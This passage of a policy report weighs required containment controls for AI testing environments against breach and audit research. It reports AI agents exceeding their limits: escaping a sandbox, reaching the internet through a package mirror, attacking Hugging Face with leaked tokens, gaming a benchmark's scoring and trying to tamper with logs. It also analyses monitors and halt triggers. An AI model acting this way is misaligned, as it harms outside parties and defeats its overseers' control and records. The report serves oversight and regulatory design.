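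The easiest requirement to meet would be an instruction to leave outside people and systems alone, which AISI had not given. The evidence on instructions is mixed. In preliminary experiments after its own incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its public products could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. But when AISI replayed its scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. A list of required controls could reasonably include clear instructions, but an inspector should not count them as a barrier.

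### What AISI has changed since

Under changes the AI Security Institute announced on 1 October, staff must justify internet access for these tests, which previously had it by default. The changes also include live monitoring that is meant to block actions as well as flag them. Institute staff describe this as the first phase of the work.

One of the changes is to test design, where AISI is adding checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going outside the task's limits. Cyber Essentials and the payment card standard have no equivalent to this change.

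OpenAI's figures suggest that this check could matter a great deal. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. No model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

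(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A rule requiring testers to show that every task has a solution within its limits before an agent attempts it would not remove the danger. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, and a solvable task can still be too hard for the model. Testers also need very hard tasks, since a test that every model passes can't measure how capable the best one is.

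### OpenAI's indirect connection

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access. On 9 July, after one of them had broken out of its sandbox onto the host machine, the network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent then went through the package mirror by exploiting weaknesses in the mirror's software, some of them unknown until the agents found them.

Once online, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to attack the company. They ran their own code on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

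OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through the message board the agents had built inside the mirror, and that about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors used.

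OpenAI therefore already had several controls that a legislator might put on a list, including sandboxes, egress controls, monitoring and logs. It lacked separate credentials for the mirror, which would be an obvious addition to such a list. Events in early July provide a rough test of how much separate credentials would have helped. Agents had used the shared login to take over the mirror in June. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the login from new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the mirror. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet through the new mirror just after midnight on 8 July.

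Separate credentials alone would therefore not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. They might have helped if OpenAI had introduced them before May, when agents built the first message board with the shared login. OpenAI trained the model that led the attack partly while that board and a route to the internet were available, and it found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Without the board, the model might have been less inclined to look for a message board in July, though nobody can test that now.

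Prompt software updates would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack either. On 19 July, in a separate chain of events, agents used a publicly known flaw to take control of a machine at OpenAI. OpenAI describes the flaw as recent, so even a 14-day deadline for installing updates, like the one in Cyber Essentials, might not have expired by then.

A ban on indirect routes looks much more promising. If neither the sandbox nor any machine it could reach had been connected to the internet, the flaws in the mirror would have let agents take control of the mirror but not reach the internet. Staff could have loaded the packages onto the mirror in advance. Andrew Chipman of the firm ProCircular argues in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* that the environment "should have been physically segregated from the public internet".

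Someone drafting a rule could have written "no direct or indirect connection" without knowing about package mirrors. OpenAI has since removed the mirror from the environment and adopted a similar rule, which prohibits indirect as well as direct internet access for high-risk workloads. But some of these workloads may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. In May, agents used an earlier version of this service to create a repository on Hugging Face, so the exception needs as much scrutiny as the mirror did.

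### The warnings before the attack

A required stop might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI's report describes several signs that agents were exceeding their limits.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the mirror in this way through June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network, and staff traced this to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
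| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity put the mirror out of service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

A rule that required OpenAI to be able to stop its tests would have added little, because staff could have stopped them in June and chose not to. A more useful rule would set out when they must stop. For example, any unauthorised connection or takeover of a shared server could trigger a halt until someone outside the testing team had established how it happened. A halt on 27 June would have come two weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems. But the repairs of early July did not go far enough, so a halt would have helped only if the investigation had gone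 further.

OpenAI's new procedure contains a trigger of this kind. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. On 27 June, the mistake came after the alert had worked.

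The evidence about these warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company limited METR and Redwood to the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the June decision. However, California's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble.

A list of required controls limited to sandboxes, filters, separate credentials and a shutdown switch would probably not have changed the outcome much. A ban on indirect connections or a compulsory stop would have made the attack much less likely. Both rules would have been harder to write in spring 2026 than they look in hindsight, but neither depends on predicting the particular flaw the agents found.

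### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest practice network, Zero Energy, shows how quickly a well-made barrier can become inadequate. It simulates a company's systems. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, which follows many defensive best practices.

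| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its success rate at about 78 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. An inspector who approved this network after testing it with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong about the next model. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

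The result does not show that monitoring and shutdown are useless. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack within four hours and needed another hour to respond, as AISI did in July, could have stopped it.

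There is also some evidence that stronger defences still work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in Irregular's own environment, so Irregular has an interest in concluding that good defences work.

Breaking into a company's network also differs from breaking out of a test because a company needs connections for its staff to work, while a lab can remove many of them. Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence against relying on complicated barriers than against removing connections. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. AISI considers its own results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached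 that level. A lab testing such a model should expect it to find flaws in filters and mirrors too.

### Whether evidence from ordinary breaches carries over

The breach studies are most relevant to ordinary weaknesses, which played a part in all three incidents. Agents used an open connection, a shared login and tokens that people had left in public. There is evidence that closing unused connections and limiting accounts reduces insurance claims, which is a reason to expect some benefit in a test environment too. The studies are a much poorer guide to how well controls work against an agent that can discover new flaws.

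Unlike most of the attackers in those studies, an agent under test starts inside the environment and has no easier target to move on to. It can also study its surroundings. In April, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox had worked out the institute's name and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite initial countermeasures.

On the other hand, a lab has advantages that a bank lacks. It decides when the attack begins, which tools the attacker has and when to switch the attacker off. It can often read the attacker's plans too. OpenAI found that its models' written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts at deception. Controls that use these advantages could work better in a lab than any control in the breach studies, but those studies can't show how much better.

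The attackers also improve faster than those hospitals faced. The main threat to hospitals took more than a decade to shift from stolen laptops to hacking. AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If the doubling time were four months, tasks would be nearly twice as long after the sixteen weeks that Australia took to publish its testing guidance, and eight times as long after a year. A before-and-after study of a new rule would then compare attackers with very different abilities.

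Models' propensity to attack has changed less steadily. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models, while newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. A rule could therefore appear to succeed or fail because a developer had changed how it trained its models.

Averages across AI labs are less useful than averages across thousands of hospitals, because there are so few labs that one unusual decision at one of them could determine the result for the whole industry. Labs also share suppliers, so a single fault can cause failures at several labs, and a single repair can prevent them. The well-known incidents may not be typical. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst. A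 fuller record would let researchers examine which weaknesses recur, even with too few labs for a statistical comparison.

Breach studies mostly count failures, but one very bad failure could matter more than all the rest. Suppose labs together have 20 minor failures a year, each costing $1 million, and a 1 in 500 chance each year of a disaster costing $50 billion. The minor failures cost $20 million a year and the disaster an average of $100 million. A rule that halved the number of minor failures would save $10 million a year, and the drop would soon show up in the records. Decades of records might not show any effect from a rule that halved the chance of disaster, even though it would save an average of $50 million a year.

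The 2026 incidents give some reason to doubt that disasters come about in the same way as minor failures, so counting minor failures may be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Anthropic's models went through a connection that a simple script would have found, while the much larger attack on Hugging Face depended on flaws that no such script could have detected. A rule that prevented every incident like Anthropic's could greatly reduce the yearly count without preventing attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

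## How required controls can make security worse

A rule that misses the most serious attacks may still be worth having if it does no damage elsewhere. But a required control can draw money and attention away from other controls, make staff careless, or reward firms for paperwork. Rules for AI testing could also leave labs knowing less about their own models. Researchers have seen signs of the general effects in hospitals and other firms, but the effects specific to AI testing are mostly predictions.

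### Effort that moves to the required control

A regulator can only require what an inspector can check. An inspector can check whether a lab has blocked outgoing connections, but not how carefully its engineers read their alerts. In *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*, Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016) model a firm with two controls, only one of which can be regulated. They show that a stricter standard for that control can lower the firm's overall security, because the firm may respond by spending less on the other.

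The result depends on how the controls fit together. Two controls back each other up if an attacker has to defeat both, as when an agent must get through a network filter and then avoid a monitoring team. Both must hold if defeating either one is enough, as when a sandbox has two separate routes to the internet. Let *s* be the chance that the regulated control stops an attack and *n* the chance that the unregulated one does. The chance that the attack fails is then:

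- *s* + (1 − *s*)*n* if the controls back each other up
- *s* × *n* if both must hold

In an invented example, a successful attack costs the lab $10 million. An unregulated control of strength *n* costs $6.25 million × *n*², and a regulated one of strength *s* costs $14 million × *s*². If the controls back each other up, the unregulated one is useful only when the regulated one fails. Once the government has set *s*, the lab chooses *n* to minimise, in millions of dollars:

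10(1 − *s*)(1 − *n*) + 6.25*n*²

This gives *n* = 0.8(1 − *s*), so the lab spends less on the unregulated control as the standard rises. If both controls must hold, the unregulated control is useful only when the regulated one works, and the same reasoning gives *n* = 0.8*s*.

| Arrangement | Required strength of regulated control | Strength of unregulated control | Chance that an attack succeeds | The same chance if compliance reduces liability |
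|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back each other up | No rule (the lab chooses 10%) | 72% | 25% | – |
| Back each other up | 40% | 48% | 31% | 37% |
| Back each other up | 70% | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Both must hold | No rule (the lab chooses 0%) | 0% | 100% | – |
| Both must hold | 40% | 32% | 87% | 90% |
| Both must hold | 70% | 56% | 61% | 75% |

When either control alone can stop an attack, the 40 per cent standard is worse than no rule. The lab strengthens the regulated control but weakens the cheaper one so much that attacks succeed more often. The standard has to exceed 65 per cent before it reduces successful attacks. When both controls must hold to stop an attack, a stricter standard gives the lab a reason to improve both, since money spent on one is wasted if the other fails.

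The last column shows the results if compliance also reduces the lab's loss from an attack, for example because a court treats it as a partial defence. The reduction is 20 per cent under the 40 per cent standard and 35 per cent under the 70 per cent standard. The lab then has less to lose, so it weakens the unregulated control further. When the controls back each other up, even the 70 per cent standard leaves the lab about as exposed as it was with no rule.

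Lee and colleagues find that, if both must hold, a stricter standard lowers security only when the reduction in liability is large and the standard is already high. If the lab's loss fell by 90 per cent of the required strength, instead of the 50 per cent in the table, raising the standard from 70 to 95 per cent would increase the chance of a successful attack from about 85 to 90 per cent.

When controls back each other up, requiring one can make security worse even if the firm's liability isn't reduced. The *Electronic Companion to “Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security”* proves that this happens when the firm's own loss from a breach is large enough. A firm with a lot to lose would already have spent heavily on the unregulated control, so it has more spending to cut.

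The model assumes that managers calculate the value of each control and adjust their spending to match. In practice, a new rule might bring a security team extra money and leave its other work untouched. A follow-up paper, *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control* (Lee, 2017), noted that few researchers had tested how standards affect the controls that regulators can't check.

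Thaw's interviews with nine heads of security come closest to showing the shift in practice. Five of the nine brought up breach notification laws, unprompted, as a major influence on their work. Most of these laws exempted encrypted data. One healthcare organisation had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. A head of security in healthcare said that the laws had "reversed the whole direction security was taking". The organisation had been strengthening its defences against increasingly sophisticated network attacks, but it moved the money to encryption with little thought about whether anyone used the data.

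Thaw explains this partly by who makes the decision. Senior managers can easily understand and check a rule such as "encrypt the laptops", so they rely less on specialists who might think another threat more urgent. He compares the result to a bank with a locked vault and an open back window.

The interviews are evidence that budgets shifted, but not that security got worse. Nobody measured whether the neglected risks led to breaches, and heads of security have an interest in rules that leave spending to their judgement. Interviewees also made the opposite complaint, that rules asking only for "reasonable" security made it hard to justify a bigger budget, because the firms regulators had punished were so negligent that almost any other firm looked reasonable by comparison.

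### Encryption and carelessness

A control can also backfire by making people feel safe. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining a yearly survey of their technology with a volunteer-run database of publicised data losses. In an average year, 1.9 per cent of the hospitals had a publicised loss.

Miller and Tucker found that hospitals using encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised data loss, after allowing for size, spending and other technology. They had expected encryption to help. The increase came from lost equipment and insider fraud, with no clear change in thefts.

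Hospitals with more valuable data might be more likely both to buy encryption and to lose data, so Miller and Tucker used the exemptions in state notification laws. In states that exempted all encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 to 52 per cent after the law took effect, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in states without such an exemption. If the exemptions affected data losses only by encouraging encryption, the extra adoption is close to an experiment. Using this method, they estimated that encryption increased data losses by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of 1.0 to 1.9.

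That estimate applies to hospitals that adopted encryption because of a legal incentive, so it is especially relevant to mandates. Miller and Tucker suggest that such hospitals may have installed it less thoroughly than those that wanted it anyway. They also suggest that staff take less care of equipment, and managers pay less attention to who can read the data, once they believe encryption protects it. In one case, a thief stole a laptop containing 28,400 patients' records from a nurse's car. The nurse had kept the username and password with the laptop, so the encryption was useless.

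Miller and Tucker call the carelessness explanation speculative, and they had no data on how staff behaved. It is also hard to believe that carelessness alone could produce the larger estimate of 1.5 percentage points. About half the hospital records in the study came from hospitals with encryption, so that estimate implies a yearly risk of roughly 2.7 per cent with encryption and 1.2 per cent without it, more than double. The survey didn't record how much of its data each hospital encrypted, and some hospitals may have bought encryption just as they were putting many more records on laptops.

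The study also measures the number of losses rather than the harm they caused. A hospital that loses two properly encrypted laptops has probably hurt its patients less than one that loses a single unencrypted laptop. But losses at hospitals that had adopted encryption were not always harmless, since all nine of the losses that led to reported consumer lawsuits happened at these hospitals.

In a lab, the same effect might lead engineers to give agents riskier tasks because an inspector has approved the sandbox. Nobody has measured this, though Anthropic's unnoticed open connection shows how long people can wrongly believe a control works.

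### Compliance on paper

Some firms meet a rule without gaining the protection its drafters intended. Thaw points out that the encryption in Microsoft Office 2003 would probably have satisfied many state laws, even though an attacker could easily break it. *Compliance Cautions* (2020) warns that organisations often mistake high audit scores for strong security.

Katulić, Sumina and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, asked Croatian engineers and managers what they expected from NIS2, a European directive that tightens cybersecurity duties for important industries. The 11 participants, who spoke in three focus groups, worked for four companies that install and maintain control systems in power plants, factories and similar sites. In about half of their answers, they predicted that owners would look for the cheapest route to formal compliance.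 In the rest, they predicted real investment, mainly because owners would fear fines. Several participants expected both. One worried that lawyers, rather than security experts, would end up in charge.

These are forecasts, but the participants also described things they had seen. After assessors found errors in its safety analysis, one owner of an industrial site kept looking for a company that would declare the analysis compliant. This is a problem for any rule that relies on paid assessors. Another owner replaced equipment infected with ransomware and wanted to record the cost as the installation of 100 metres of cable. The first case concerned industrial safety rather than cybersecurity, and neither shows how common such behaviour is. The participants also sell services to the owners they were criticising.

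Minimal compliance may still be an improvement. Participants said most of the systems they worked on had few or no technical protections, and some let an intruder reach everything from a single point. A firm that installs a firewall on such a system only to comply is probably safer than before. Leading AI labs already have sandboxes, filters and logs, so they would benefit less from a rule that produced only paperwork.

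### Less testing, or testing under another name

An AI lab can avoid required controls by running fewer dangerous tests, whereas a hospital can't stop treating patients to avoid a data security rule. If each test requires a new threat model, a shutdown drill and a separate network, managers may drop the tests that seem least likely to change a release decision.

Required controls can increase total harm if they reduce testing, because testing also prevents harm. In an invented example, a lab's tests do $20 million of harm to outsiders in an average year. There is also a 2 per cent chance each year that the lab overlooks a dangerous ability that does $2 billion of harm after release, which adds $40 million on average. A strict rule cuts the harm from tests to $5 million, but it also leads the lab to test less, so the chance of overlooking the ability rises to 3 per cent. Expected annual harm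 rises from $60 million to $65 million, even though far fewer containment failures appear in the official record.

The claim that labs would respond to a rule by dropping tests is a prediction. The nearest observed case is AISI's temporary pause in its highest-risk hacking tests, which suggests that better containment can interrupt testing without ending it. But AISI exists to test models, and a company that wants to release a model has more reason to skip a test.

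A lab could also keep running the same agents and call the work something else. A rule that covers only "evaluations" would encourage this, because labs give agents similar tasks and tools in training and in ordinary research. The danger is the same whatever the work is called, since OpenAI's agents also had a route to the internet during some of their training. No lab is documented to have relabelled tests to avoid a containment rule, but labs have not yet faced a binding rule of this kind.

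### Safer tests that reveal less

Labs may also comply by making tests less realistic. Cutting off internet access, for example, can make a model look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. A bare environment may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

How much a lab would miss depends on the test. AISI's Zero Energy exercise revealed a large jump in hacking ability with a simulated company, so evaluators can learn a lot without letting an agent attack a real one. A simulation is less useful for testing whether an agent can deceive strangers or adapt to a website that the simulation's designers never saw. No study has yet run the same models in strict and loose environments to measure how many dangerous abilities evaluators miss in the strict one.

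### Shutting out independent evaluators

The downside of restricting outside evaluators is better documented, although so far labs have imposed the restrictions because of security worries, not a legal mandate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. They also get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

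Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss dangerous abilities. If evaluators see a model only after release, its safety filters can hide what it can do, and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. With deeper access, evaluators can test a version without filters, adjust the model to bring out hidden abilities, or check whether it scored poorly because it refused to answer. The argument is plausible, but they support it with earlier research and company reports rather than a direct count of abilities that evaluators missed.

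The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes the same problem from the security side. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It reports that developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

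Developers have some reason to fear giving evaluators deeper access. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Deeper access can also help a rival work out how a developer built its model, and an evaluator with an unfiltered model could use it for an attack.

Both publications came out before the July incidents and deal mainly with people stealing or misusing models, not with agents escaping. The incidents gave developers another reason for caution, since several happened in an outside company's environment. A strict containment rule could put more pressure on small evaluators by favouring large organisations. If a compliant environment costs $2 million a year, a developer that runs 200 evaluations pays $10,000 for each, while a small evaluator that runs five pays $400,000 for each. The evaluator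 might give up its most dangerous tests, leaving the developer to check its own work.

### Designs meant to avoid these effects

| Possible effect | Evidence so far | Design meant to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves away from other controls | Heads of security reported it; lower overall security is a prediction | Make the standard strict, or leave the control out of the rule |
| Staff become careless | Hospitals with encryption had more publicised losses; carelessness is a guess at the reason | Give no safe harbour for bare compliance |
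| Firms comply only on paper | Individual cases | Have inspectors test the control in use |
| Labs test less | One temporary pause, after an incident; otherwise a prediction | Require a minimum set of tests before release |
| Labs relabel tests | Prediction | Apply the rule to what the agent can do, whatever the purpose of the run |
| Tests become less realistic | Prediction | Allow justified exceptions that come with extra safeguards |
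| Evaluators lose access | Restricted access is common; the effect of a mandate is a prediction | Require developers to provide secure access |

Both theory and data support the case against a safe harbour. In Lee and colleagues' model, security and social welfare are higher when the firm bears more of the liability for a breach. Miller and Tucker oppose blanket exemptions for encrypted data because these encourage firms to buy encryption software and neglect staff training and control over who can read the data. Legislators could make protection conditional. Some states, including New York and Indiana, withdrew the exemption if a thief had also obtained the encryption key. A containment law could let a lab cite its compliance in court unless it had ignored an alert or knew of another way out of the environment.

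How strict a standard should be depends on how the controls work together. If both must hold, Lee advises regulators to set the standard for the visible control as high as they would if they could regulate both. A ban on internet routes fits this advice because one open route is enough for an escape. If the controls back each other up, Lee recommends a lower standard than a regulator who ignored the hidden control would choose. In the earlier model, a moderate standard can be worse than none. A drafter who cannot tell how labs would adjust their monitoring might do better to require a few controls in full than many in part.

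Thaw suggests that rules should avoid naming a technology or refer to standards that a technical body keeps up to date. That would deal with obsolete encryption, though it wouldn't stop managers from overspending on whatever the current standard requires.

Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *COMMAND*, propose requiring firms to spend a fixed share of their resources on security and letting them choose the controls. A lab would then have no reason to favour a control merely because the law named it. In their simulations, defenders lost nothing to attackers in about 65 per cent of scenarios without a mandate and 73 per cent when they had to spend 10 per cent of their assets on security. But the simulations assume that this spending makes attacks more expensive, and a regulator would mainly need to know whether that is true. A lab might also meet its quota by counting ordinary engineering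 as security.

The best designs for outside evaluators try to make access safer without restricting it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators examine a model over a controlled connection, without receiving a copy, and using accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could use a secure room at the developer's offices. Some tools for examining a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow for very large models. Signatories to the European code of practice have already committed to giving independent evaluators enough access, time and resources, but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as enough. A containment rule could settle part of this by requiring developers to host outside tests in their own compliant environments, at a price small evaluators can afford.

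## What audits cost and what they detect

Any rule for evaluation environments needs somebody to check whether labs follow it, and such checks can miss a lot. In the payment card industry, which has two decades of experience with them, researchers got six scanning services to certify a website that still had serious flaws. There is weak evidence that better auditing makes data breaches rarer.

### Three kinds of audit

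An auditor's work depends on the kind of rule. This comparison is a rough guide.

| Kind of rule | Task | Skill | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Compare the settings with a list | Network engineering | Configurations, templates and credentials | Shortest, and a script can repeat much of it before every run |
| Outcome-based | Try to break out | Expert hacking, plus a model as capable as those the lab will test | A working copy of the environment | Longer, because a failed attempt means little unless the attackers had time to look |
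| Management-based | Judge the plan and whether staff follow it | Security, AI evaluation and judgement about risk | Confidential records, transcripts and interviews with staff | Probably longest, with a new review after each major change |

Each of the 2026 incidents called for a different audit: a settings check for Anthropic's open connection, a breakout attempt for the flaws in OpenAI's package mirror, and a review of the reasoning behind AISI's decision to allow internet access.

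Auditors can conclude only what their access allows. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2, with more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

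### Scanners that certify flawed websites

Firms that take card payments online have to pass a remote security scan every quarter. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how much these scans detect. They built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle find. They then ordered scans from six commercial services, fixed only what each service told them to fix, and repeated the scan until the site passed. The services' contracts restricted publishing test results, so the study identifies the services by number.

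| Service | Price | On the industry's approved list | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

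Scanners 1 and 4 used the same scanning system, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same result.

Some flaws remained because the services missed them, and others because the services found them but did not require a fix. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the industry's guidelines, that is an automatic failure, but only two services treated it as one.

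Scanner 2 certified the site even though it had seven flaws that the guidelines require merchants to fix, and no other service found any of those seven. Combining all six reports would have raised the number of flaws found only from 21 to 22, so hiring more auditors adds little if they all check for the same things.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. Most of the sites had no flaw that the researchers classed as high severity, since the study's counts imply that at most 28 per cent did. The most common flaw, a failure to verify scripts loaded from other sites, affected 63 per cent. The researchers assumed that the merchants had passed their scans, because banks require it, but could not confirm this.

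The study did not test on-site audits, in which an assessor inspects the systems and interviews staff. Most merchants are too small to need them. An assessor on site can see much more than a remote scanner, but on-site audits can fail too. According to *Compliance Cautions*, auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, two months before its large breach.

### How much a pass should reassure

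Suppose an auditor checks 100 evaluation environments for certification, and 30 of them have a hidden route to the internet. The auditor passes all 70 sound environments and some of the faulty ones. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the faulty environments the auditor catches.

| Faulty environments caught | Faulty environments that pass | All environments that pass | Chance that a certified environment is faulty |
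|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 97 | 28% |
| 50% | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| 90% | 3 | 73 | 4% |

Before the audit, an environment chosen at random has a 30 per cent chance of being faulty. If the auditor catches only a tenth of faulty environments, a pass lowers that chance to 28 per cent, so a manager who relaxes because of the certificate is making a mistake. A failed audit is much more informative, because this auditor never fails a sound environment.

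A second audit of the same quality would lower the chance to about 26 per cent if the two audits' misses were unrelated. The chance would stay at 28 per cent if both auditors used the same checklist and missed the same routes, which is closer to what happened with the card scanners.

### Gaps in the standards

An auditor who checks every item on a list can still miss a fault the list leaves out. For *Compliance Cautions*, six researchers read three American security standards line by line, looking for problems an organisation could have while complying perfectly. The standards cover federal tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid. The researchers found 148 problems, 81 of them in the tax standard.

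The tax standard, for example, tells technicians how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but does not require them to check that the backup is clean, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data. The standard also required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down.

The researchers showed 49 of the problems to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 more were plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although the US standards institute NIST says such programmes were never meant for that.

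The card standard applies only to the part of a network that holds card data, so a firm with no security anywhere else could pass. An audit that covered only an AI lab's sandboxes would have a similar gap. It would not have covered OpenAI's package mirror, which was outside the sandboxes.

A gap in a standard does not always leave an organisation exposed. The New York City officials who reviewed the tax standard already had extra safeguards, including a system that raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network. They also rated the problems as less likely to occur than the researchers had. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) found that organisations providing essential services add their own measures where they think the rules fall short.

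### Whether imperfect audits deter neglect

An audit may lead a firm to fix faults that the auditor would never have found. Suppose that fixing a fault costs a firm $100,000, the fine for leaving it is $1 million, and the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it. Leaving the fault costs the firm $200,000 on average, so fixing it is cheaper, even though the auditor would probably miss it. But if the firm knows that the fault isn't on the auditor's checklist, it won't expect a fine, and the audit gives it no reason to fix the fault.

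The card scanners offer some support for this. Every service required the researchers to remove a default database password and close web folders that anyone could browse, and none of the 1,203 live sites showed either flaw. Only Scanner 2 flagged unverified scripts, which were found on 63 per cent of live sites. Merchants may therefore fix only what the scanners require. However, all four approved services also required the researchers to switch off an outdated encryption protocol, and 62 per cent of live sites still supported it. Default passwords might also have been rare without any scans.

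In *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?*, Liu (2020) studied the accountants who audit listed American companies. These auditors must decide whether a company's financial data are reliable, so they test passwords, access rights and other computer controls. To limit selection effects, Liu looked for events that improved an auditor's work but that the client had not chosen, and tracked breaches among clients that kept the same auditor.

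| Event | Change in a client's yearly chance of a breach | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator inspects the auditor for the first time | 0.4 percentage points lower | About 20% lower |
| Another client has to correct its published accounts | 0.7 points lower | About 40% lower |
| Another client, in a different state, has a data breach | 0.7 points lower | About 40% lower |

The regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspected different auditors for the first time in different years. Clients whose auditors had not yet been inspected served as the comparison group. Liu attributes the other two results to auditors learning from an embarrassing failure and checking their remaining clients more closely.

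None of the three results is secure. The inspection result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and breaches had begun to fall the year before the inspections. The result for auditors whose clients had breaches was no longer significant when Liu allowed conditions to change differently in each state. The result based on corrected accounts held up better, though the effect took at least two years to appear.

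Liu also found larger reductions at companies that already had strong internal controls, although the difference was not significant in every test. Good auditors may help most where managers are willing to act on what they report. If audits mainly deterred neglect, careless companies would probably have improved most. Liu warns that fewer breaches alone would not justify requiring more auditing, because the study did not weigh all the costs.

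### Staff time and money

The scans are cheap. The services that Rahaman and colleagues tested charged about $240 to $3,000 a year. Most of the cost of a fuller audit is staff time.

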